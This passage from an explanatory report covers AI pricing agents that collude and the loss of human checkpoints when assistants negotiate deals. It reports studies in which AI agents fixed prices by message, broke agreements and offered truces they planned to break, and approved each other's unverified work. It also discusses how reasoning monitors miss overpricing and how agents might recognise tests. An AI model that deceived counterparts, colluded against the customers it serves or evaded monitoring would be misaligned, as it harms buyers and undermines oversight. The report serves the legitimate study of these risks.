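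Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. When one firm's agent had the first version and the other's had the second, both charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the second version charged the lower price and earned more. A firm therefore has some reason to prefer an agent that undercuts.

### Newer models and vending machines

Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the more collusive instructions, and the model still priced above the competitive level. The average price was $1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. They describe it as about halfway, which better fits the median price of $1.72 and the average profit.

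Some other developers' models behave similarly. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, ran nine models in the same kind of market, with every agent in a market using the same model. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopolist's, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 with two sellers, GPT-5 0.56 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.37. Five of the six open-weight models scored below zero because they competed so hard that they earned less than in the competitive equilibrium.

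One of those five was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5. Keppo and colleagues used a model of the same size that DeepSeek had built on Qwen-2.5 and trained to reason, and two copies of it settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. Reasoning may explain the difference, but Keppo and colleagues also showed their agents up to 100 rounds of history, while Lee and Park's agents saw only the previous prices and their own total profit.

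Agents can collude on more than prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents selling several goods divided the market between them without communicating, so each faced less competition in its own part.

Agents that can message one another sometimes fix prices openly. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* describes a simulation by the testing firm Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each ran a vending machine on the same street for a simulated year and could email one another. Early on, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to accept a minimum price of $2.15 per drink and then charged $2.14. Over the year, Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 offered some of its truces while planning to break them.

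Fish and colleagues' duopolies and the vending machine simulation suggest different problems. In the duopolies, prices stayed high without either agent proposing a price to the other. In the vending machine simulation, the models repeatedly made agreements, and customers probably gained whenever one collapsed. The vending machine account is second-hand, and its figures come from a contest in which the models also had to outperform each other. That goal gives an agent a reason to hurt its rivals even when doing so costs it money.

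Collusion can also develop without prices. *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, an article in Rzeczpospolita, describes a September 2026 experiment at Stanford and Georgia Tech in which pairs of agents that worked together for a long time began to break the rules by approving each other's work.

### Does it depend on the prompt?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations with two sellers and a made-up demand formula, so the high prices could be an artefact of the set-up. The wording of the prompt clearly affects how high prices go, but it is harder to find ordinary wording that removes the effect. Fish and colleagues told the agents that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later, which should weaken the threat of punishment. The average price was $1.685, almost the same as without the instruction, and the agents mentioned price wars more often. Prices also stayed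 high with random changes in demand and with products of unequal quality.

The information an agent receives seems to matter at least as much. Bichler and colleagues studied a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer, which creates the strongest incentive to undercut. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period still kept prices well above cost. But when agents received summaries of their own results and updated their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 periods, their prices moved close to the competitive level.

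To find out which difference was responsible, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with less extreme demand. Whether the agent chose a single price or assigned probabilities to several made little difference. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history had the largest effects. They ran each variant only five times and the results varied widely, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. A seller could easily change both features, but it would have little reason to if the changes lowered its profit.

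### Does it survive more sellers?

More sellers should make collusion harder. Suppose *n* identical sellers share a market and the cheapest takes every customer. Each colluding seller earns 1/*n* of the total profit. A seller that undercuts the others takes nearly all of it until they respond, and the competition that follows leaves nobody any profit. The high price can last if each seller values the next period's profit at no less than 1 − 1/*n* of this period's, which is 50% for two sellers and 80% for five. Firms that reprice daily value tomorrow's profit at more than 80% of today's, so if five sellers fail to collude, impatience is unlikely to be the reason.

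Keppo and colleagues tested markets with two to five sellers and concluded that collusion fails at five. However, they compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and that price falls as more sellers compete. Lee and Park give $1.37 for three sellers in the same market, and the same demand formula gives about $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Above the competitive price for that many sellers |
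|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Collusion weakened with more sellers but did not disappear. Against the corrected benchmark, prices were about as far above the competitive level with four sellers as with two. With five sellers, prices had not settled after 1,000 periods, and the lowest price at the end was $1.51.

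Lee and Park found a steeper decline from two to three sellers. Sonnet 4.5's score dropped from 0.98 to 0.36 and GPT-5's from 0.56 to 0.27, though both stayed above zero. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports that five GPT-4 firms that set output rather than prices also kept the market price above the competitive level. Most of this effect came from the leading firms producing less. The paper includes only three runs of this experiment.

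Collusion seems to break down more reliably when sellers differ from one another than when there are more of them. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, two patient agents held prices 22% above the competitive level, but a patient agent paired with one that cared only about the current period held them 10% above. When only one agent could see its rival's past prices, the figure was 7%. Pairs of a language model and a Q-learning program never settled, and their prices ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues paired their high-price agent with a learning program that stayed one or two price steps below it. The program took 71% of the profit, and the agent gave up its high price after about 200 periods.

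These results fit the evidence from German petrol stations, where partial adoption didn't raise margins in the smallest markets. But a difference between assistants doesn't always prevent high prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger and a smaller model from the same family, prices stayed 21% above the competitive level because the small model followed the large one.

### Does it happen with real customers?

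Simulated shoppers may also be easier to overcharge than real ones, particularly if real shoppers send assistants that compare every shop. But even perfect comparison shopping does not prevent collusion in theory, and it didn't in Bichler and colleagues' winner-takes-all market. It makes undercutting more profitable, but it also lowers profits in the price war that follows. If the headphone shops' customers always buy the cheapest pair, an undercutter takes the whole $20, and competition leaves both shops with no profit. The threshold becomes (20 − 10)/(20 − 0) = 1/2, slightly lower than 5/9.

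Field data are more limited. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but this can have other causes, such as better forecasts of demand. They also report that airlines including Delta, and the resale site Xianyu, have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Keppo and colleagues consider these uses too recent for large-scale public data to exist. There is good evidence that pricing software can soften competition in a real market and that language models can do so in simulations, but no study has yet shown this for language models in a real market.

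### Bargaining in private

Pricing agents in these experiments usually see each other's prices, but two assistants negotiating over a sofa exchange private messages, and no other shop sees what the customer paid. This should make collusion between shops harder. If a shop has only a 25% chance of learning that its rival gave a discount, the patience threshold rises from 56% to 83%. Hiding the rival's price also had one of the largest effects in Bichler and colleagues' tests.

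The buyers' own assistants could undo this protection. Buyers commonly ask for a discount by saying something like "Another shop offered me $480", which reveals the first shop's price to the second. If thousands of shopping assistants repeat one shop's quotes to another, the shops' agents regain much of the information that private bargaining hides. A buyer's assistant could instead say only that it has a better offer, but the shop would have less reason to believe it.

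Privacy also makes collusion harder for outsiders to detect. Assad and colleagues could study petrol prices because Germany requires stations to publish them. A shop that bargains separately with every customer has no single price to publish, and its rivals' agents can write to it over the same channels as its customers. An authority would need the transaction records, including refused offers, to find out whether several shops had stopped discounting at the same level.

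### One provider for both sides

Sellers that use the same pricing company can collude through it, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Clark and Ershov describe the software as the hub, which takes in data from every seller and passes information or recommendations back, so the sellers can coordinate without contacting one another. By 2023, tenants and other plaintiffs in the United States had brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords.

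General-purpose models create a weaker link, because two shops may use the same model without sending each other any data. Fish and colleagues kept their agents' queries out of the model's training so that training could not become a hidden channel between the two firms, but they leave open whether that channel could ever matter. Sharing a model may by itself make collusion easier. Keppo and colleagues found that pairs of related models colluded, while pairs of a language model and a Q-learning program did not. If a few providers supply most shops, the real market will look more like the pairs of related models.

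A single provider can also supply both the buyer's and the seller's assistant, as Anthropic did in its office market. That provider could learn that a bicycle's seller would accept $60 and its buyer would pay $100, and could steer the price anywhere between them. A 5% commission would give it a small reason to prefer a high price, since it would earn $4.60 on a $92 sale and $4 on an $80 one. It would have a much stronger reason if the seller were a merchant that pays it for thousands of assistants.

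If the buyer's assistant conceded for that reason, the two assistants would be cooperating at the expense of one of their own users. The buyer would have trouble noticing, because a rival provider's assistant might also have agreed to $92. Repeating the negotiation with a different company's assistant for the buyer would show whether the shared provider made a difference. Providers could also keep the two sides' data apart and forbid their assistants from treating each other differently, but an outsider would have to check that they did.

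### Buyers' assistants that bid low

Collusion can also help buyers, and their assistants may not need to pool demand as the washing-machine households did. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. The higher bidder won and paid its bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value, leaving no profit.

Agents told that higher bids win more auctions bid close to the full value. Agents told that lower bids lead to lower payments bid much less. In that case, the two bidders each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, which left the seller roughly 77%. Ordinary users might well cause the same low bids, since "Don't pay more than you have to" is a natural thing to tell a shopping assistant. With only two bidders and 12 runs per wording, we can't tell whether the result would hold in auctions with many bidders.

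Competition law covers firms that fix the prices they pay or the prices they charge. EU rules apply to "undertakings", meaning anyone engaged in economic activity, which generally excludes households buying for themselves. But the company whose assistants organise the pooling is an undertaking, and so are small shops that pool their orders. They would have to show that they were buying jointly to cut costs, not simply agreeing on a maximum price.

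### Detecting it

Researchers can calculate the competitive price in an experiment because they wrote the demand formula, but an investigator has to estimate it in a real market. Lee and Park suggest that investigators run statistical tests on prices and profits, for example to check whether prices stay above the estimated competitive level. They note that these tests require data on the whole market and may not reveal which agent was responsible.

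Language models write out some of their reasoning, and reading it can reveal some collusion but not all. Lee and Park compared what the agents wrote with how their prices moved. The Claude models stated cooperative intentions and priced accordingly, so a reader could have caught them. GPT-5 accurately described which prices influenced which, but still charged more than the competitive price. Checking only whether an agent's reasoning is honest would therefore miss this overpricing.

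Lee and Park claim in their paper's full title that monitoring this reasoning cannot detect collusion, which goes too far given the Claude results. Their narrower conclusion, that monitoring is not enough on its own, is better supported. A keyword search would also do poorly, since fewer than 0.3% of the sentences in Fish and colleagues' experiment mentioned a price war. Asking the model doesn't help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a shop to collude, it answered no.

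Clark and Ershov suggest testing the software before a firm uses it, by simulating a rival that cuts its price and watching how the agent responds. An agent that matches the cut may just be competing. One that drops far below its own most profitable price, stays there and then returns to the old level is behaving like the punisher in the headphone example. Lee and Park warn that an agent might recognise such a test and change its behaviour. The weak punishment that Fish and colleagues measured suggests that agents could also pass the test and still keep prices high, because they never need to punish.

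Collusion may continue after it is discovered. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that agents that had learned to approve each other's unverified work kept doing so after the reward for it ended. Wiping their memory stopped this, but leaving part of it often did not. If pricing agents behave the same way, a company that changes an agent's instructions to stop collusion should probably also clear its memory.

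### The law as it stands

US and EU competition law both distinguish between agreeing on a price and arriving at the same one independently. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. In 1954 the Supreme Court held that companies do not break the law merely by knowingly behaving alike. So if two agents keep the headphone price high because each expects the other to punish a price cut, probably neither they nor their owners have broken the law.

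The $2.15 price floor would be different. US law treats an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself, even if one of them breaks it immediately. Using software to carry out the agreement doesn't protect the people who made it. In 2015 a seller of posters on Amazon pleaded guilty after he and his competitors agreed on prices and used pricing programs to set them. It is less clear whether a firm has agreed to something when only its assistant exchanged the messages, and courts will have to decide.

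US officials have signalled that they won't accept ignorance as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement in the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He also said that a company cannot claim to have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. His remarks describe what a company should do, but they don't make tacit collusion a crime.

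EU law is somewhat broader. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so informal contact that reduces uncertainty about a competitor's plans can be illegal. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, a Lithuanian online booking system sent travel agencies a message that it was capping their discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, but that sending the message did not by itself prove that they had read it. It is unclear how this rule would apply to a shop whose assistant receives a rival's proposal in an inbox that no employee opens. However, the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a firm is responsible for its algorithm much as it is for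 an employee.

Most of the recent disputes involve shared software. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, and the settlement it proposed in November 2025 would stop the company from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. In August 2025, however, a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software, holding that these separate licences did not in themselves restrain trade.

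California passed AB 325 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method, including software, that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The statute forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt the recommended price. It also makes antitrust lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff only has to make a conspiracy plausible and no longer has to present facts that tend to rule out independent action.

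### Could liability reach too far?

California's definition of a common pricing algorithm is broad and doesn't distinguish private data from prices that anyone can read on a website. Two corner shops that each ask the same assistant to check the other's prices could be using one. They would be liable only if there were a conspiracy or coercion, but the lower bar for lawsuits means they might have to pay to defend themselves before a court found that there was neither.

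A rule that made firms liable for high prices regardless of any agreement would go much further. Fish and colleagues describe merchants who act in good faith, ask their model whether it will collude, are told it won't, and still end up with collusive prices. Small differences in wording had large effects on those prices, so a shop could break such a rule by telling its agent to focus on long-term profit. Clark and Ershov add that it is hard to establish with certainty that collusion caused a high price. Shops might respond to such a rule by hiding competitors' prices from their agents, which would also prevent deliberate undercutting.

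The opposite risk is that nobody is responsible for a harm that customers pay for. The current rules focus on communication because people who collude without it leave no record of how they set prices. Software has a pricing rule that an authority can examine or at least test. Clark and Ershov propose looking for pricing rules that make collusion more likely and telling firms to avoid them. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that for language models such a review must cover the agent's instructions, what it sees, how it summarises the past and how often it acts.

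A duty to test would be a compromise between these positions. A seller would be liable if it started using a pricing agent without checking how the agent responds to a competitor's price cut, or if it ignored a bad result, but not merely because prices turned out high. This would be hardest for small shops, which can't run thousands of simulated sales and usually can't see how a provider built its agent. It would make more sense for the provider to run the tests and publish the results, since it supplies the same agent to many competing sellers and can see how copies of it behave together.

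## The loss of human checkpoints

A human checkpoint is a point at which a person sees a pending action and can stop or change it. An ordinary sale between two people has several, although nobody designed them. A shop owner whose agent sets prices may never see what customers pay, and people whose assistants buy, sell or book for them may not see the terms either.

### What people do before they agree

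Suppose Maya, who runs a second-hand shop, wants to buy a box of lamps from Tom, a private seller. Before they agree, each of them can do at least five things:

- *Notice something odd.* If Tom writes $8 and plainly means $80, Maya can ask.
- *Feel reluctant.* Maya may not want to squeeze a man who is clearing out his late mother's flat. Tom may hesitate to write that the wiring is safe when he hasn't tested it.
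- *Ask somebody.* Maya's colleague may remember that the last box of lamps took a year to sell.
- *Sleep on it.* The claim that another buyer is coming at six has less force the next morning.
- *Consent.* Each says yes to particular terms and remembers having done so, which helps if they disagree later.

People do these things unreliably. Reluctance also keeps some people from asking a fair price, and anyone who waits overnight to answer an offer may lose it. An assistant can do some of these things too. A good one would question the $8, and it could wait a day if its user told it to. But an assistant can't act on a reluctance its user never mentioned, and Anthropic's book swap showed how much a short chat leaves out.

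### Two assistants, no witnesses

When only Maya has an assistant, Tom still reads the messages and can stop the sale. If each person independently spots half of serious mistakes, two people reading would catch 75% of them and one would catch 50%. When both use assistants and neither reads the messages, as in Anthropic's office market, they catch none until the goods arrive.

Speed is one reason people drop out of the process. The simulated supply contracts settled in about three rounds. At ten seconds a round, that is half a minute, less time than most people need to read the result. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, and predicts that some will become agent-only because agents are faster or cheaper.

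The volume of agents' work also makes it harder for people to check. According to Wilmers and colleagues, by August 2026 interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Few households use agents this heavily, but a shopper has no colleagues to build such tools.

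Users often don't read their assistants' logs, and each can see only their own. If Maya wonders why Tom's assistant suddenly dropped its price, the reason is in Tom's log. When both users approve deals out of habit, each may also assume that the other has checked them.

### How closely people look when an agent asks

The best data on how users handle approval requests come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this was followed by "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Earlier Anthropic research, cited in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, found that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

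A high approval rate is little evidence on its own of whether people read the prompts. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 99% of them. To test whether people were reading, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A separate classifier that automatically reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

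The testers added very little as a second check. They refused only six commands that the automatic check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automatic check alone.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic sells the product that contains the check. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is even weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing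 different work.

Independent research in other fields found similar habits before language models existed. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right, but people who see many irrelevant alerts also learn to ignore the relevant ones.

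The design of a warning can greatly affect whether people heed it. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied more than 25 million warnings shown by web browsers. Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which often appear on harmless sites, but only about a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. Similarly, in Anthropic's data, users rejected 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Plans may simply need more changes than commands do, but the gap also suggests that people can still judge when they are asked rarely and about something they care about.

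Experienced users rely less on approving each action and more on interrupting the agent. Resilient Cyber reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. The same users step in more often when something looks wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This is a sensible way to supervise a programmer's agent, because the user can watch the work and usually reverse it. It works less well for a sale, because interrupting Maya's assistant after it has written "deal" doesn't release her from the promise.

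Nobody seems to have run the planted-prompt experiment with deals. People may be more careful with money than testers were with a borrowed computer. But someone who knows programming can recognize a dangerous command, while a buyer can tell that $92 is a bad price only if they know that $80 was available. Having people approve each deal would probably catch wrong items and misplaced decimal points but miss most prices that are slightly too high.

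The question will soon matter outside programming. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that the automatic check would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The check screens for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, so a safe but overpriced purchase might pass.

### Forty deals a day

Suppose Maya's assistant closes forty small deals a day with other people's assistants, and she needs 45 seconds to read each one. Reviewing them all would take 30 minutes a day. If two of the deals are above $50 and she reviews only those, it would take 90 seconds.

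The other 38 deals go through without her seeing them. If her assistant is slightly worse than its counterparts and loses $1 on each, she loses $38 a day, or $11,400 over a year of 300 working days, though no single deal would have caught her attention.

Reading the 38 deals would take her 28.5 minutes. If she caught every bad price and got her dollar back each time, she would save $38, or $80 an hour. She would save about $5, or $11 an hour, if she caught 13.6% of them, as the testers did, and $4 an hour at the 5% rate of a tired reviewer. The threshold therefore looks sensible. If her two large deals each contained a $10 mistake, 90 seconds of reading could save her up to $20.

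She can find the small losses more cheaply by looking at the total. Suppose that prices for such goods vary for ordinary reasons, with a standard deviation of $4 per deal around the usual price. One deal that is $1 too expensive is invisible in that variation. The average over *n* deals varies much less:

standard error of the average = $4 / √*n*

After a six-day week, *n* is 228 and the standard error is about 26 cents, so an average loss of $1 is easy to detect. Maya needs usual prices to compare against, and she may not have them for odd second-hand goods. But a weekly comparison would reveal small, repeated losses that she would probably miss while making forty approvals a day.

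A seller's assistant can also exploit a threshold. If it learns Maya's limit, it can price a $55 lamp at $49 to avoid her attention, which costs the seller $6. It can avoid her attention without a discount by splitting a $90 order into two $45 orders. Applying the threshold to everything she buys from one seller in a week would prevent this, though a seller with several accounts could still get round it.

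### The case against checkpoints

Human checkpoints make users miss deals. If an offer stays open for ten minutes and Maya checks her phone once an hour, she has a 1 in 6 chance of seeing it in time. If Tom also has to approve and checks his phone equally often at unrelated times, the chance that both see it is 1 in 36, so out of forty deals a day, about one would close. Keeping offers open for an hour would solve this, but a seller with other buyers has little reason to wait.

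A buyer who insists on approving deals therefore loses out to buyers who don't. In simulated markets, whoever answered first had a strong advantage, so removing the checkpoint can help a user even if it makes the average deal somewhat worse. If everyone removes it, they all lose its protection and nobody answers faster than anyone else. Maya can't fix this alone, but a marketplace could by giving every user the same hour to confirm.

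Waiting for the user's approval can also help in a negotiation. "I'll have to ask my business partner" is an old way to resist pressure, and an assistant that can't close a deal without its user can honestly say the same. The user can abuse this by letting the assistants agree, refusing the deal, and then asking for a better price. If both users did that, they would have to keep negotiating after their assistants had agreed.

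The more serious objection is that approval by a tired user gives false comfort. Maya may set looser limits because she believes she is checking her assistant's deals. Her approval can also count against her later, because it authorises a deal that her assistant had no authority to make. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way a human operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. An approval button can similarly shift blame from the company that provides the assistant to the user.

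These objections apply much more to frequent, hurried checkpoints than to rare ones. Waiting a day to sell a house usually does little harm. Some users will also knowingly accept a slightly worse deal to save effort.

### Five ways to keep a person involved

In Maya's case, the main arrangements compare like this, supposing that four unusual events occur each day:

| Arrangement | Her time per day | Works best against | Gets past it |
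|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each deal | 30 minutes | Wrong item, absurd price | Slightly bad prices; anything late in a long list |
| Spending limit | None, once set | Very large losses | Any bad deal under the limit |
| Signed mandate | None, once signed | Disputes over what she authorised | Vague or outdated instructions |
| Notice with a right to cancel | 0 to 30 minutes | Mistakes that show up later | Notices she doesn't read |
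| Return to the user on defined events | 3 minutes | Unusual deals | Events that nobody foresaw |

A *spending limit* is the simplest to enforce, because a payment system can apply it without relying on the assistant's judgement. In February 2026 a crypto-trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip but sent everything it had, which it put at about a quarter of a million dollars. Boston 25 News' *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* reports that its developer had told it to "make no mistakes". A cap of $500 per transfer would have prevented nearly all of the loss. Coinbase lets customers set such caps for trading agents and keeps the agent's money in a separate account.

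A *signed mandate* moves the user's consent earlier. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses two kinds of mandate. If the user is present, they sign the finished basket, with its items and price. If not, they sign an instruction in advance, such as "buy two concert tickets for up to $200 when they go on sale", and the assistant shows it as proof of its authority. The signature is cryptographic, so any later change to the text can be detected. It proves that the user approved the text, but not that they read it.

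Mandates also carry a risk specific to bargaining, because Tom's assistant could read in Maya's mandate that she will pay up to $100. The mandate should therefore prove that an offer is within her limit without revealing the limit. Cryptographers have methods for this, but a marketplace that passes on the signed text instead would give the other side a large advantage.

Instructions given in advance also become outdated. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Employee Share Plans* describes an executive who holds £250,000 of her employer's shares and tells an agent to keep them below 25% of her £1 million portfolio. She then moves £200,000 in cash to another account, which leaves the shares at 31% of what the agent can see, so it sells £50,000 worth to bring them back to 25%. She never decided to sell that day, but if she had moved the cash because she knew bad news was coming, the sale might still be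 insider dealing. The article argues that human influence has moved "upstream", into the mandate and the data the agent works from. Ordinary users usually face a simpler problem, such as an instruction to restock lamps that stays in force after they have stopped wanting lamps.

*Notice with a right to cancel* gives users back the chance to sleep on a decision. UK law gives consumers 14 days to cancel most online purchases from a business, with exceptions such as hotel bookings for particular dates. It gives no such right in a private sale, so Maya and Tom would depend on their marketplace to provide one. Cancellation also shifts the burden to the other user. If Maya's assistant could cancel freely, it could reserve five boxes of lamps and keep only the best one, as some assistants might do with restaurant tables. A short cancellation window that applies equally to both users, or a small deposit,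 would limit this.

Under *return on defined events*, a person reviews only the unusual cases. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes Kai, an engineer who lets the automatic check approve all his own coding but reviews each comment that Claude writes on his behalf about another team's code. Kai reviews whatever reaches other people, but in an encounter everything does. The events therefore have to be narrower, such as the first deal with a new counterpart, a price 15% away from the recent average, or a request for private information. Ordinary software should detect as many of these events as possible, because if the assistant decides whether an offer is unusual, a counterpart that has misled it can also keep the user from hearing about the offer.

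### What lawyers can teach assistants

The Financial Times reported in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026) that Anthropic has been consulting law firms on when an agent should check with its user. The article relies on two people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to NDTV Profit, the company wants to understand how lawyers represent a client while honouring fair outcomes. It is also considering how often an agent should seek guidance during a negotiation, and how the agent should judge another AI system's reliability without becoming increasingly suspicious.

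An assistant that trusts another user's assistant too much may not notice when it needs help, while one that distrusts everybody will ask its user about every offer. The user would then start approving offers by habit.

Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer must tell the client about a settlement offer and follow the client's decision on whether to accept it. The lawyer mostly chooses the tactics. A client can authorise a settlement in advance, for instance anything above $50,000, and can withdraw that authority at any time. An AI assistant could work the same way, negotiating freely, closing deals within a range the user has set, and referring any other offer to the user.

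The comparison with lawyers is limited because a lawyer may spend weeks on one settlement and can lose the right to practise for misconduct, while Maya's assistant closes forty deals in a day and needs no licence. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that Anthropic also drew a comparison with other professions in its research on the book swap. US stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. AI agents may need an equivalent certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. That test might help users more than another approval button, because an assistant that misunderstands its user won't ask at the right times.

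### Who has to honour a deal that nobody saw

US law doesn't require anyone to have read a contract made by two programs. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

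Most disputes will arise over that condition. Suppose Tom told his assistant to take no less than $60 and it sold the lamps for $40. The 1999 act's drafters thought of an electronic agent as a tool, and people are generally responsible for what their tools do, so Tom would have to deliver the lamps. If courts treated the assistant like a human agent who exceeded their instructions, Tom would have to deliver only if Maya reasonably believed, because of something Tom had done, that the assistant had authority. He had put it in charge of the sale, so he would probably lose either way. The drafters also foresaw programs that act autonomously, and left courts room to adapt.

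The act protects people who make mistakes when they deal with a program, but the protection doesn't carry over well to encounters. If Tom himself typed $8 instead of $80 to Maya's assistant, and it gave him no chance to correct the error, he could withdraw by promptly notifying her and returning what he had received. This rule covers only errors made by an individual, so if Tom's assistant wrote the $8, he would have to rely on the general law of mistake. That law usually helps him only if Maya knew or had reason to know that the price was wrong, or if holding him to it would be grossly unfair.

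When AI assistants negotiate a sale, the person who benefits from a mistaken price may not have seen it, so it can be hard to say whether anyone knowingly took advantage of the mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar difficulty in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Because of a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, one trader's program had sold a currency at about 250 times its market price, with programs also carrying out the other side of the trades. The exchange noticed the next day and reversed them. The court asked what the seller's programmer had known when he wrote the program, found that he hadn't been trying to profit from somebody's mistake, and held that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but a language model sets its price during the negotiation, so there may be no programmer whose knowledge could settle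 the question.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) published a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which has no legal force until a country adopts it. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

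Under this rule, Maya probably couldn't insist on the lamps for $8, but she probably could for $40, because a low price isn't surprising in a second-hand sale. The rule therefore protects people from absurd deals but not from the losses caused by having a slightly weaker assistant. It also doesn't settle what Maya "should have known" about a message she didn't plan to read.

Clubic points out that French law treats the power to act for someone else as a mandate, which the Civil Code has regulated since 1804. The holder may not act outside the mandate's terms. This limit would suit the signed instructions that Anthropic is considering, but only a person can hold a mandate.

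### Who pays when the deal was a mistake

Maya may have to honour the contract with Tom and still want to recover the money from the company that supplied her assistant. The closest published terms on who bears such a loss are those for AI trading agents. A comparison of five financial platforms by the website Finder, carried by Boston 25 News, found that all five put the risk of a bad decision on the customer. Robinhood's customers assume all risk for trades by agents they connect, and Robinhood does not supervise or audit those agents. Deposit-style insurance for brokerage accounts covers missing assets when a broker fails, but not trades the customer never intended.

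Businesses have less room to blame their own agents. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed the passenger about a discount. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A private seller might face a similar claim. If Tom's assistant told Maya's that the wiring was safe, and it wasn't, she could probably undo the purchase under US contract law, because an important false statement can be enough even if Tom didn't mean to deceive her.

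The ordinary process for disputing card payments fits these cases badly. Trusted Agents' *The Agentic Shift* relays an argument that the usual evidence, such as the shopper's location and browser data, doesn't exist when software makes the purchase. There is also no standard category for complaints that the agent misunderstood what its user wanted, or that two agents disagreed about the terms. A bank that can't classify the complaint may ask only whether the customer authorised the agent, which the customer did.

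A 2026 report on agentic AI and consumers by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warns that agents could steer people towards outcomes that benefit the agents' makers, for example by presenting a sponsored product as a bargain, according to Futurism. The CMA expects this risk to grow as people give agents more autonomy. An approval prompt gives little protection against such steering, because the same assistant writes the summary that its user approves.

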